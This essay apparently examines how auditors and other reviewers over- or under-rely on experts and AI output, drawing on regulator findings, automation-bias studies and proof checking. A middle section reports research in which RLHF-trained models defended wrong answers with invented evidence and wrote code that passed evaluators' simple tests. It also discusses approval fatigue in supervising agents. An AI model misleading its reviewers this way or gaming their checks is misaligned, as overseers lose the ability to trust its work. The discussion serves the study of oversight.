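One company hired an outside expert to value its derivatives. The audit team assessed the expert's competence, objectivity and independence, and wrote a high-level memo on the key assumptions. But it didn't corroborate or challenge those assumptions, or test the valuation model. Carla made much the same mistake when she relied on her tool's test results without opening the summaries.

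On another audit, the team asked a property expert from its own firm to review the discount rates and yields used in some valuations. The team obtained no formal scope for this work, no written report and no conclusion. It also didn't get the detailed calculations from the company's expert, so it had little to evaluate even though two experts had been involved.

For some of the properties, the same team worked out its own range of acceptable assumptions, but the range was very wide, and the team accepted the valuation because it fell inside. Suppose a building is worth £100 million and the auditor's range runs from £60 million to £140 million. The auditor would approve a valuation of £135 million as readily as one of £100 million. In Goldman's terms, the probability of approval is about the same whether the figure is right or £35 million too high, so the approval is almost no evidence that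 the figure is right.

Another team relied partly on a second valuation that wasn't independent of the first. The managers had valued part of a business using a forecast in which customer growth was 37 times the current level. The auditors obtained two alternative valuations from an expert firm the managers had used. One was a draft based on the same profit forecasts, so it would have been too high for the same reason. The other valued the land for a different use, and the auditors did no further work on it.

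A team can also ask good questions and still fail to reach a judgment, because the questions make no difference if the team would accept any answer. One set of auditors challenged managers about several aspects of a provision (an amount set aside for a likely future cost) and obtained answers, but didn't evaluate them. The working paper was also missing from the final file.

Some of these failures let through real errors. In one impairment model, the managers had included overseas tax reliefs that they expected to claim for 15 years. The model mistakenly continued the reliefs forever, and the group wasn't eligible for them anyway. The auditors missed both mistakes. To illustrate with invented figures, reliefs of £10 million a year, discounted at 8%, would be worth £125 million if they lasted forever and about £86 million over 15 years. An auditor who noticed only that the reliefs should stop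 would have corrected £39 million of the error and approved the remaining £86 million.

In the most complete failure, a bank's auditors engaged an outside firm, which the FRC calls "firm X", to help with expected loan losses and the value of financial instruments. The auditors didn't sufficiently assess whether firm X was competent, define which work was its responsibility, supervise it or assess what it produced. The FRC concluded that they therefore lacked sufficient evidence in every area where firm X had worked.

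### Good reliance on experts

The same inspections found many auditors using experts well. In the valuation of assets and liabilities, 52% of the FRC's examples of good practice involved specialists. That figure doesn't measure how often specialists improve an audit, but it makes it hard to argue that auditors should simply rely on them less.

In one example, an audit team and its experts checked the logic of a pension model used by a whole sector and found an imprecision that led to an adjustment in the accounts. An auditor could easily have accepted the model on its reputation, because other people may already have scrutinised it extensively. Popular AI tools carry the same risk, since each user may assume that somebody else has done the checking.

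On another audit, the team engaged an outside actuary to help with an insurer's long-term provisions. The auditors thoroughly assessed whether the actuary's report was sufficient. They also analyzed for themselves why the provisions had changed over the year, and checked that the actuary had addressed the main changes. They could do this without repeating the actuary's calculations.

Challenging the managers sometimes had a large effect. One team asked a company to review its patents line by line, which led to a further write-down of about three and a half times the threshold for a material error. Another team sent confirmation requests to all of a company's key customers, who accounted for over 99% of its revenue.

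Good auditors also made their experts' reasoning easier to review. For each key pension assumption, one team set out what the accounting standard required, what the managers had chosen, what the auditor's expert thought and what the team concluded, so a reader could tell the expert's view from the auditor's. In another audit, data specialists translated complex computer code into plain English for the rest of the team.

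### Missing work or missing paperwork

When inspectors find no evidence that an auditor challenged an estimate, the auditor may have accepted it without thinking, or may have thought about it carefully and written nothing down.

Deloitte's response to the FRC gives some support to the kinder explanation. The firm traced some findings to knowledge its auditors gained during the audit or in earlier years but hadn't recorded in the file. This happened where senior people were heavily involved in the details, which also made it harder for them to step back and ask whether the evidence was sufficient. A firm has an interest in describing a failure as a documentation problem, but Deloitte also concedes that its auditors' judgment may have suffered.

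An audit team at Forvis Mazars attended counts of a retailer's inventory but didn't keep a record of the results. The team also didn't properly assess the differences between the counts and the company's records, so better documentation alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

The record can also describe work that nobody did. In one case from the FRC's appendix, auditors checked an investment company's fees against spreadsheets that the managers said came from outside administrators. The auditors didn't get the spreadsheets directly from the administrators or do enough to verify that they were authentic. They also didn't compare the fees with bank statements, so their descriptions of the work in the published audit report and to the audit committee were inaccurate. The inspectors could discover this because the file contained the tests as well as the description.

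Findings that an auditor missed an actual error, as with the tax reliefs, depend less on how complete or accurate the record is. Even if those auditors did more thinking than they recorded, they did not correct the model.

### Relying on systems and tools

Auditors have made similar mistakes with reports about computer systems. A bank or other company often pays an outside provider to run its systems, and the provider hires an independent auditor to report on its controls. The company's own auditors can then use this report, much as an audit firm might use a vendor's test results for an AI tool.

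In one case, an outside provider ran a bank's main activities, including deposits and withdrawals. According to the assurance report, some of the provider's controls would work only if the bank had suitable controls of its own, but the bank's auditors didn't identify or test them. An AI vendor's claim that its product is safe "with human review" similarly depends on the customer's staff reviewing the output. If nobody checks whether they do, the vendor's assurance doesn't apply.

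On another audit, the assurance report covered only the first three months of the period. The auditors said they had used it only to assess risks. But they didn't explain how they had enough assurance without it, or do enough to confirm that key access controls had worked for the whole period. AI tools raise this problem too, since a model can change after it has been tested.

Auditors can also fail to resolve discrepancies that software finds. An EY team used data analytics on every transaction in a major source of revenue and found material differences between the amounts customers owed and the cash records. The FRC found inadequate evidence of how the team had tested a significant portion of the entries behind those differences.

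In June 2025, the FRC reviewed how six firms certified their automated tools and found that the firms did not measure the tools' effect on audit quality. This is a serious gap, because a tool can pass every test before release and still make audits worse. Suppose auditors used to pick 60 suspicious entries by hand, five of which were wrong, and investigated them all. A new tool flags 600 entries, including 20 wrong ones, but the team still has time to investigate only 60. If the team picks those 60 at random, it will find about two errors, compared with five before.

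To find this out, the firm would have to compare what audit teams find with and without the tool, perhaps by running both procedures on the same accounts for a while. Counting how often teams use the tool wouldn't reveal it. These comparisons take time, which is presumably one reason firms avoid them.

Inspectors have less to report about newer AI. The FRC says that AI-enabled techniques, such as scoring transactions for risk and automatically matching them to evidence, are increasingly common, but that it saw limited use of generative AI in the audits it inspected. This is partly because nearly all the audits in the 2026 review covered financial years that ended between June 2024 and May 2025, so the inspections provide little evidence about tools that firms introduced later.

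Some firms now use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write audit documentation. In July 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) announced a review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor its use in audits. The FRC also reports that some firms have changed their hiring to favour curious people who question and challenge, partly because staff might rely too much on automated output.

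### AI errors that got past people

Other fields already have public examples. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the federal government on the country's welfare compliance system. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the errors after publication, and the corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI tool. Looking up a reference takes a few minutes and no special expertise, so the work wasn't too difficult for reviewers to check.

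Omissions are harder to catch. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to a drug maker that had used AI agents to write production documents. Under US manufacturing rules, a drug maker's quality unit is responsible for approving or rejecting its procedures and specifications. A reviewer could overlook a required test missing from an AI-written procedure as easily as the refund clause missing from the summary of contract 27.

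The FRC's own website seems to contain a much smaller AI error. The FRC used an AI tool to convert its October 2025 report, *Audit Quality Review*, from a PDF into a web page, and warns at the top of the page that no human has verified the conversion. According to the page, 18% of the key findings on impairment concerned the accuracy of managers' models, and 5% concerned parent companies' investments in their subsidiaries. But the appendix describes only one finding on the accuracy of models and four on those investments, so the tool appears to have swapped the two labels when it converted a pie chart.

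The sentence reads just as well with the labels swapped, so a proofreader who didn't open the appendix or the original chart would have had no reason to question it. The FRC did at least avoid implying that somebody had checked the page. It warns readers who need reliable figures to use the official PDF.

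## Professional scepticism and the pull of the machine's answer

Many of the auditors whom inspectors criticised could have obtained the evidence they needed and had the power to reject the work, but they accepted somebody else's answer. Auditing standards try to prevent this by requiring professional scepticism, and researchers have studied how well auditors manage it. In related experiments by psychologists and computer scientists, people often accept a machine's wrong answer, but auditors have also discounted good evidence because a machine produced it.

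### What scepticism requires

ISA 200, the international standard on an auditor's overall objectives, defines professional scepticism as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of misstatement through error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence. In AS 1000, the PCAOB gives a similar definition and lists what the auditor's scepticism includes:

- evaluating evidence objectively, whether it supports or contradicts what the managers claim
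- staying alert to signs of error or fraud
- not settling for evidence that is less than persuasive
- assuming neither that the managers are honest nor that they are dishonest
- considering possible bias, both the managers' and the auditor's own

An attitude is hard to inspect, but an auditor can leave evidence of doing most of these things. The auditor's own bias presumably includes automation bias, although the PCAOB doesn't name it.

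International auditing standards have recently become more explicit about contrary evidence. The IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains changes to the standards on fraud and on whether a company can stay in business. The changes apply to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. When auditors respond to a risk of fraud, they must not favour evidence that supports the managers or avoid evidence that may contradict them. When they assess whether the company can stay in business, they must consider all the evidence they have obtained, but they don't have to search exhaustively for more.

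The board also removed two passages from the fraud standard that might have encouraged too much trust. One mentioned the auditor's past experience of the managers' honesty. The other let the auditor accept documents as genuine unless there was reason to believe otherwise. The IAASB staff add that software can support an auditor's scepticism, for example by finding unusual trends, but doesn't replace it.

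An auditor with an AI summary can easily collect only evidence that supports it, without meaning to. They could check every statement in the summary of contract 27, find each one correct, and still miss the refund clause. To find evidence against the summary, they have to start from the contract, or from a list of terms that would change the accounts.

### Neutrality or doubt

Under PCAOB standards, auditors start out neutral about managers' honesty. Others favour presumptive doubt, which means assuming some dishonesty unless the evidence indicates otherwise. Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, compared the two attitudes in an experiment with 96 auditors at a large firm in the Netherlands. They used one questionnaire that reflects neutrality and another that measures how little a person trusts others. The distrust score predicted sceptical judgments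 and decisions better, particularly when the company's control environment was riskier.

Quadackers and colleagues see this as support for presumptive doubt, since the standards call for more scepticism when the risk is higher. But more sceptical judgments aren't necessarily more accurate. Suppose an auditor approves 90% of accurate summaries and 60% of inaccurate ones, so Goldman's ratio is 1.5. The auditor then becomes more suspicious and approves only 60% of accurate summaries and 40% of inaccurate ones. They now stop more errors but also send back four times as many accurate summaries. The ratio is still 1.5, so their approval is no stronger evidence that a summary is accurate than before.

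This extra suspicion might still be worth it if errors do a lot of harm and rejecting a summary takes little effort. But approvals become more informative only if the auditor gets better at telling good summaries from bad ones. Knowing the tool's weaknesses can help. If the tool often omits refund clauses but almost never gets a price wrong, an auditor with limited time should spend more of it checking for missing refund clauses than checking prices.

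### Checking the pieces

Auditors can also work hard on the wrong question. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they audit estimates such as fair values and impairments. The standards allow several approaches, but the auditors overwhelmingly chose to check the details of management's estimate. They described verifying it piece by piece, with little critical analysis of the whole.

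The auditors' own accounts of what goes wrong fit this description. They mentioned failing to notice that an estimate conflicted with other company data or with conditions outside the company, and relying too much on specialists to find and challenge the critical assumptions.

An estimate can be wrong even when each of its inputs passes review. Suppose an estimate is the product of five inputs, and managers have set each one 3% too high. An auditor who accepts any input within 5% of their own figure will accept all five, but the estimate will be about 16% too high, because 1.03⁵ is about 1.16. To address this problem, the revised international standard on companies' survival has auditors consider whether judgments that are reasonable individually might together indicate bias.

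Griffith and colleagues don't think the auditors were acting in bad faith. They blame the emphasis on verifying the managers' model in standards and firm policies, and the division of knowledge between auditors and specialists. They also argue that the way regulators inspect audits reinforces the habit. If so, inspectors may be encouraging some of the behaviour they later criticise.

Interviews with 24 people can't establish how many errors this approach lets through, but the same thing could plausibly happen with AI output. When a tool cites a passage for every statement, the reviewer has a list of things to verify and may feel that the review is finished once they have checked them all.

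### Comfort from specialists

Bringing in a specialist doesn't necessarily make auditors more critical. Griffith (2019), in *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values*, drew on interviews with 28 auditors and 14 valuation specialists. She concluded that auditors use specialists to create "comfort, but not insight", and tend to make the specialists' work conform to their own views.

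Griffith's 2014 dissertation, *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, describes how auditors edit specialists' work and delete information they consider extraneous. Specialists sometimes add caveats to flag matters that may need follow-up. Some auditors find these helpful, but others see them as the specialists' attempts to limit their own responsibility, and ignore or discount them.

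An auditor can therefore rely on a specialist too much and too little at the same time. They may count the specialist's involvement as support for the estimate while leaving out the part of the specialist's work that raises doubts about it.

Griffith also tested these caveats in an experiment where auditors evaluated a biased estimate along with work from their own firm's specialist. A caveat improved the judgments of auditors who saw the client as less credible. Those who saw the client as more credible discounted the caveat, though it could have been just as useful to them, and judged the biased estimate more reasonable.

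### Discounting evidence because it came from a machine

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a computer's advice more than identical advice from a person. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues tested whether auditors do this. An earlier version of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail.

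The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest firms, with about four years' experience on average. Each imagined auditing a bank that had set aside money for bad loans. Evidence from the auditor's own firm suggested that the bank had set aside too little and so overstated its earnings by $28 million. The firm and the bank's managers disagreed about the value of the property securing the loans. The firm had looked at three property price indices, while the managers had used only the two most aggressive.

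The researchers told some auditors that the firm's evidence came from its human specialists, and told others that the same evidence came from its AI system. They also varied whether the bank had updated its property values by applying market data uniformly or by relying more on its staff's judgment. The auditors then said how large a correction to the bank's accounts they would propose.

| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Average correction if the bank used a uniform process | Average correction if the bank relied on staff judgment |
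|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.8 million | $22.1 million |
| AI system | $11.2 million | $19.9 million |

The $11.2 million figure differs from the other three, which don't differ from each other by a statistically significant amount. When the bank's process looked structured, auditors proposed corrections $8.6 million smaller if the contrary evidence came from the AI system. Auditors in both groups had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when its process was more structured, but only those in the AI group proposed clearly smaller corrections as a result.

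These auditors may have felt sceptical about the AI system, but doubting it meant agreeing with the managers. A uniform process also gave little protection against bias, since the managers could still choose which indices it used.

The results don't fit well with the idea that the auditors had good reasons to doubt a new system. The case described both sources as equally accurate and reliable, and the two groups gave similar ratings for how credible their firm considered their source. The AI group worried more about the source's expertise, but adjusting for that didn't change the conclusion. If the auditors simply thought the AI system was worse, one would also expect a clear gap between the groups when the bank relied on staff judgment.

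The researchers excluded 29 people who answered questions about the case incorrectly. With everyone included, they could no longer show that the source of the evidence changed the effect of the bank's process (p = 0.16). Only 4% of participants had worked with an AI system on an audit, so auditors who now use such tools every week may react differently. The published paper by Commerford and colleagues still reports the same general result, that corrections were smaller in response to the AI's evidence, particularly when the managers used relatively objective inputs.

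Rejecting evidence just because a machine produced it is no more a judgment than accepting it for that reason. An auditor who mentally halves every figure from an AI system does so whether the figure is right or wrong. This is the same mistake Ben made, though it looks more respectable. The auditor may have a sincere theory about machines, but it doesn't help them tell which figures are wrong.

How a firm describes an AI tool can also affect how much its auditors rely on it. Gies College of Business (2025) reports on a later study by two of the same researchers, Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla, in which the description of an AI's ability to adapt influenced trust and reliance. A good description might help auditors decide sensibly what to doubt, but a sales pitch could change their reliance without giving them any information about the output they are reviewing.

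### Accepting the machine's wrong answer

Most of the older research on automation found that people relied on it too much. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice even when other, completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

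Expertise reduces the pull of the machine's answer but doesn't remove it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

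Rare errors are also harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

If reviewing documents works in a similar way, improving an AI tool will make its reviewers worse at catching errors, though the overall result could still be better. With 1,000 outputs, an error rate of 50% and a 7% chance of missing each error, 35 errors get through. With an error rate of 1% and a 30% chance of missing each one, only three do. The firm is much safer with the better tool, but it can't assume that its reviewers still catch 93% of the errors.

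Newer experiments use language models, whose mistakes come in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the unmodified recommendations, and the other half received a version with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three cases.

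Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each participant belonged to. The group with unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

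The average gap of 14.4 points in top diagnoses may understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, since half of the cases in the flawed group had no planted error. If the whole gap came from the other half, it was about 29 points in those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, roughly 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their gap in the cases with errors would be about 41 points. These are rough calculations, because seeing one bad recommendation could also change how a physician handles the next case.

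The trial doesn't establish how much harm the errors did compared with having no AI, because it compared flawed advice only with good advice. Good advice probably helped some physicians reach diagnoses they would otherwise have missed, so part of the gap between the groups may be help that the flawed-advice group didn't get. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. But for a hospital that already relies on the tool, the difference between good and flawed advice still matters.

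### Output trained to win approval

Language models raise a further problem because developers often train them on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people tend to approve wrong answers that sound convincing, this training could reward the model for sounding convincing.

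Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people evaluate outputs from before and after such training. In one task, 35 people judged answers to questions about long passages. They had three minutes to decide, and were given the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

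The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used ratings of answers and arguments for this kind of task, and the other used general preferences from a website where people compare chatbots.

| Task and training | Wrong outputs that people approved | Verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | Rose from 41.0% to 65.1% | Rose from 42.9% to 58.5% |
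| Questions, general preferences | Rose from 46.7% to 70.2% | Rose from 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming | Rose by 18.3 percentage points | Rose from 31.3% to 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved their outputs more often. With the task-specific training, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They had a financial incentive to judge carefully, since a correct verdict on a question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50.

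The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. In programming, their code was harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. In a pilot study, the evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, compared with about 34 in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval. The trained model produced some programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

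Auditors could create a similar problem without noticing. Suppose they always check the price and payment date in a summary but rarely look for missing refund clauses. A developer who trains the tool on their approvals would reward correct prices, correct dates and smooth prose, but not completeness. The auditors would approve more summaries, and the tool might seem to have improved.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to this study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined its code and found that the question-answering model saw only a short part of each passage during training. By their estimate, 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. The model that supplied the rewards didn't see the passage at all. This training could teach the question-answering model to be persuasive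 but could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance. They also found that the original setup cut off about a third of the programming problems. The original study's first author told them that the limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

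The criticism of the training is strong. The original results are poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, and the reported effect is probably too large. But Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also accept the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

The results about the evaluators depend less on how the models became persuasive. People who had the passage in front of them approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. A reviewer with a few minutes for each contract has no obvious reason to expect to do much better with a summary that is wrong but persuasive.

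### Supervising agents

When an agent works through many steps, its supervisor has more to approve and less time for each approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of oversight weakens the abilities it depends on. The user has to pursue their own goal, grant permissions, check results and anticipate harm at the same time. After approving many requests, people may stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

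Suppose an agent asks the auditor for permission five times for each of the 40 contracts. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 200 requests would take an hour and 40 minutes, and most would be harmless. The one that matters might be a request to leave out an appendix the agent couldn't open. It would look much like the others, and by then the auditor would have clicked "approve" dozens of times without bad consequences.

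Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who supervise coding agents. These developers use shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover a mistake, and supervision is meant to catch those cases.

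Their paper is a review and an argument, with no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence about fatigue with coding agents comes from people describing their own work, so it can't provide a detection rate. More research supports the older idea behind the paper. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails.

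Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, because developers can use people's interactions with an agent to train later models. If a tired supervisor approves a bad step, that approval could be used in training as evidence that the step was good. This would combine approval fatigue with the problem that Wen and colleagues tried to study.

### What helps

Researchers have tested several remedies, but mostly on tasks much simpler than an audit. The results are usually better evidence of whether a remedy helps than of how many more errors an auditor would catch with it.

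One remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI more often if they saw its decision first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making users think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. In the experiment, which had 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

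Time is probably a bigger problem in auditing. If reading a contract takes half an hour, reading all 40 before opening the summaries takes 20 hours, which uses up most of the time the tool was supposed to save. The auditor could read only a few contracts first, or answer one narrow question about each contract before opening its summary, such as whether the customer can return the goods. Answering the narrow question takes less time than reading the whole contract, but it protects only against errors that the auditor thought to ask about.

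*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This raises both halves of Goldman's ratio, so the approvals may be no more informative. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, every answer to a question came with an argument, and people still approved most of the trained models' wrong answers.

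A citation is more useful than an argument because the reviewer can look it up. But Mitchell and colleagues report that some people treat the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Citations also do little to help the reviewer notice omissions.

General warnings, like those AI products already carry, are easy to add, but they are the same for every output, so they can't help a reviewer decide which outputs to doubt. Specific warnings are more useful. In Griffith's experiment, the closest evidence from auditing, a specialist's caveat improved the judgments of auditors who saw the client as less credible, but auditors who trusted the client more discounted it.

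Training alone isn't enough. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. The course may have helped somewhat, but we can't tell from this trial because there was no untrained group for comparison.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) reports an older experiment in which training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing events that the computer had failed to report. Crews of two were no better than individuals at avoiding either kind of error. For an auditor, this suggests that training may help with an invented discount but not with a missing refund clause, and that a second reviewer who looks at the same summary may not help with either.

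Changing how auditors think about the task seems more promising. In *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) tested a mindset intervention that made auditors better at finding contradictory information in different parts of an audit and using it in their analysis. Additional tests suggest that the auditors improved because they thought differently, not because they worked harder. If this carries over to AI output, it could be an easy remedy, although the effect might fade as a reviewer works through dozens of summaries.

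Accountability can also reduce automation bias. In an experiment reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less of this bias among participants they made accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had high error rates despite being paid for correct verdicts, but they all had a similar incentive, so they might have done even worse without it.

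What the reviewer is accountable for matters a great deal. Griffith and colleagues' interviews suggest that inspections can reinforce the habit of verifying an estimate piece by piece. Auditors have a reason to tick off all 40 summaries if they expect questions about whether the file is complete, but they have a reason to open contract 27 if they expect someone to ask which contracts allow returns and how they know.

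## Reviewing work the reviewer could not have done

Forming a view before seeing the machine's answer is one of the more promising remedies for automation bias, but it only works if the reviewer could have reached an answer unaided. AI systems now produce some work that almost none of their reviewers could have done.

A reviewer who could not have done the work can still judge part of it. Suppose a program factors 8,051 as 83 × 97. Finding those factors by trying one prime number after another takes 23 divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. A reviewer who does the multiplication knows that the answer is right, but not how to factor the next number or whether anyone needed the factors of 8,051.

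| What the reviewer judges | In a mathematical paper | In the summary of contract 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The proof has no gaps | The summary matches the contract and leaves out nothing important |
| Understanding | The reviewer can explain the main idea and where it would fail | The reviewer can explain how the refund clause affects the sales figure |
| Relevance | The theorem is the one the paper promises, and worth knowing | The summary covers the terms that matter for revenue |

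A reviewer may be able to judge only one of these, and a signature doesn't show which they judged. Mathematics shows the difference well because software can now settle most questions of correctness.

### A sign error among 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, covering 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the same construction. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, partly to repair proofs and correct statements. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total. However, some of the changes were minor, and nobody could have reviewed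 all 722 manuscripts so quickly.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no such code. How Lean works is a better reason to trust it than this pattern, which is weak evidence because the three manuscripts shared a single error and most of the 722 had no code anyway.

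### What a proof checker settles

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer checks every step of a formal proof against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Somebody writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems already proved. A wrong sign would normally cause the kernel to reject the proof, because the next step would no longer follow. Confident prose, which misled many of the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment, has no effect on the kernel's check.

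People have found at least one bug that made Lean's kernel unsound. But Leo de Moura, who created Lean, points out in his slides *Lean* that other programs can check exported proofs independently.

Writing formal proofs used to take people years. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and has 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof has 13 million lines, which nobody is going to read.

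Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at this code. He tried to run the check on his own computer, but it soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the check succeeded. Buzzard didn't redo the proof or read most of it, but he withheld his approval until he had run a test that the proof could have failed.

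A reviewer first has to rule out a few ways to fake a proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends checking that Lean compiles the file with the main theorem and that the proof uses only three standard axioms. Otherwise an author could add a false axiom or use the command "sorry", which skips the proof. Anyone who can run these checks can detect both, even if they don't understand the mathematics.

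### What it leaves to people

Lean's editor puts two blue ticks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The official manual warns that the ticks mean something only if the formal statement matches the intended meaning.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless in practice because Lean would reject any proof of a false statement.

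A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the statement accidentally covered only cases in which c is smaller than a. Then aⁿ alone is larger than cⁿ, so the statement is trivially true. Lean would accept a very short proof and show the blue ticks, and a reader who didn't examine the statement might think somebody had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

The OpenAI manuscripts are a less extreme case. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4, not the main result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reviewer who approved every manuscript with Lean code as "checked" would have been wrong about 13% of them.

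The length of a proof has little to do with how hard its statement is to check. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contains a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that its maintainers have checked, so a reviewer of the 13-million-line proof can compare the proof's statement with Mathlib's. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is much harder to check. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification, but the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully.

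He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a wrong definition had dropped a group from the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But a definition that was too broad could add extra groups to the list, and the theorem would still be true. So the proof rules out only some mistakes in the statement, and people have to look for the rest.

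### Understanding why it is right

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which objects to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could leave no time for this.

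In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The human proof of the classification already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and interpreting an AI's proof may also take a group of mathematicians.

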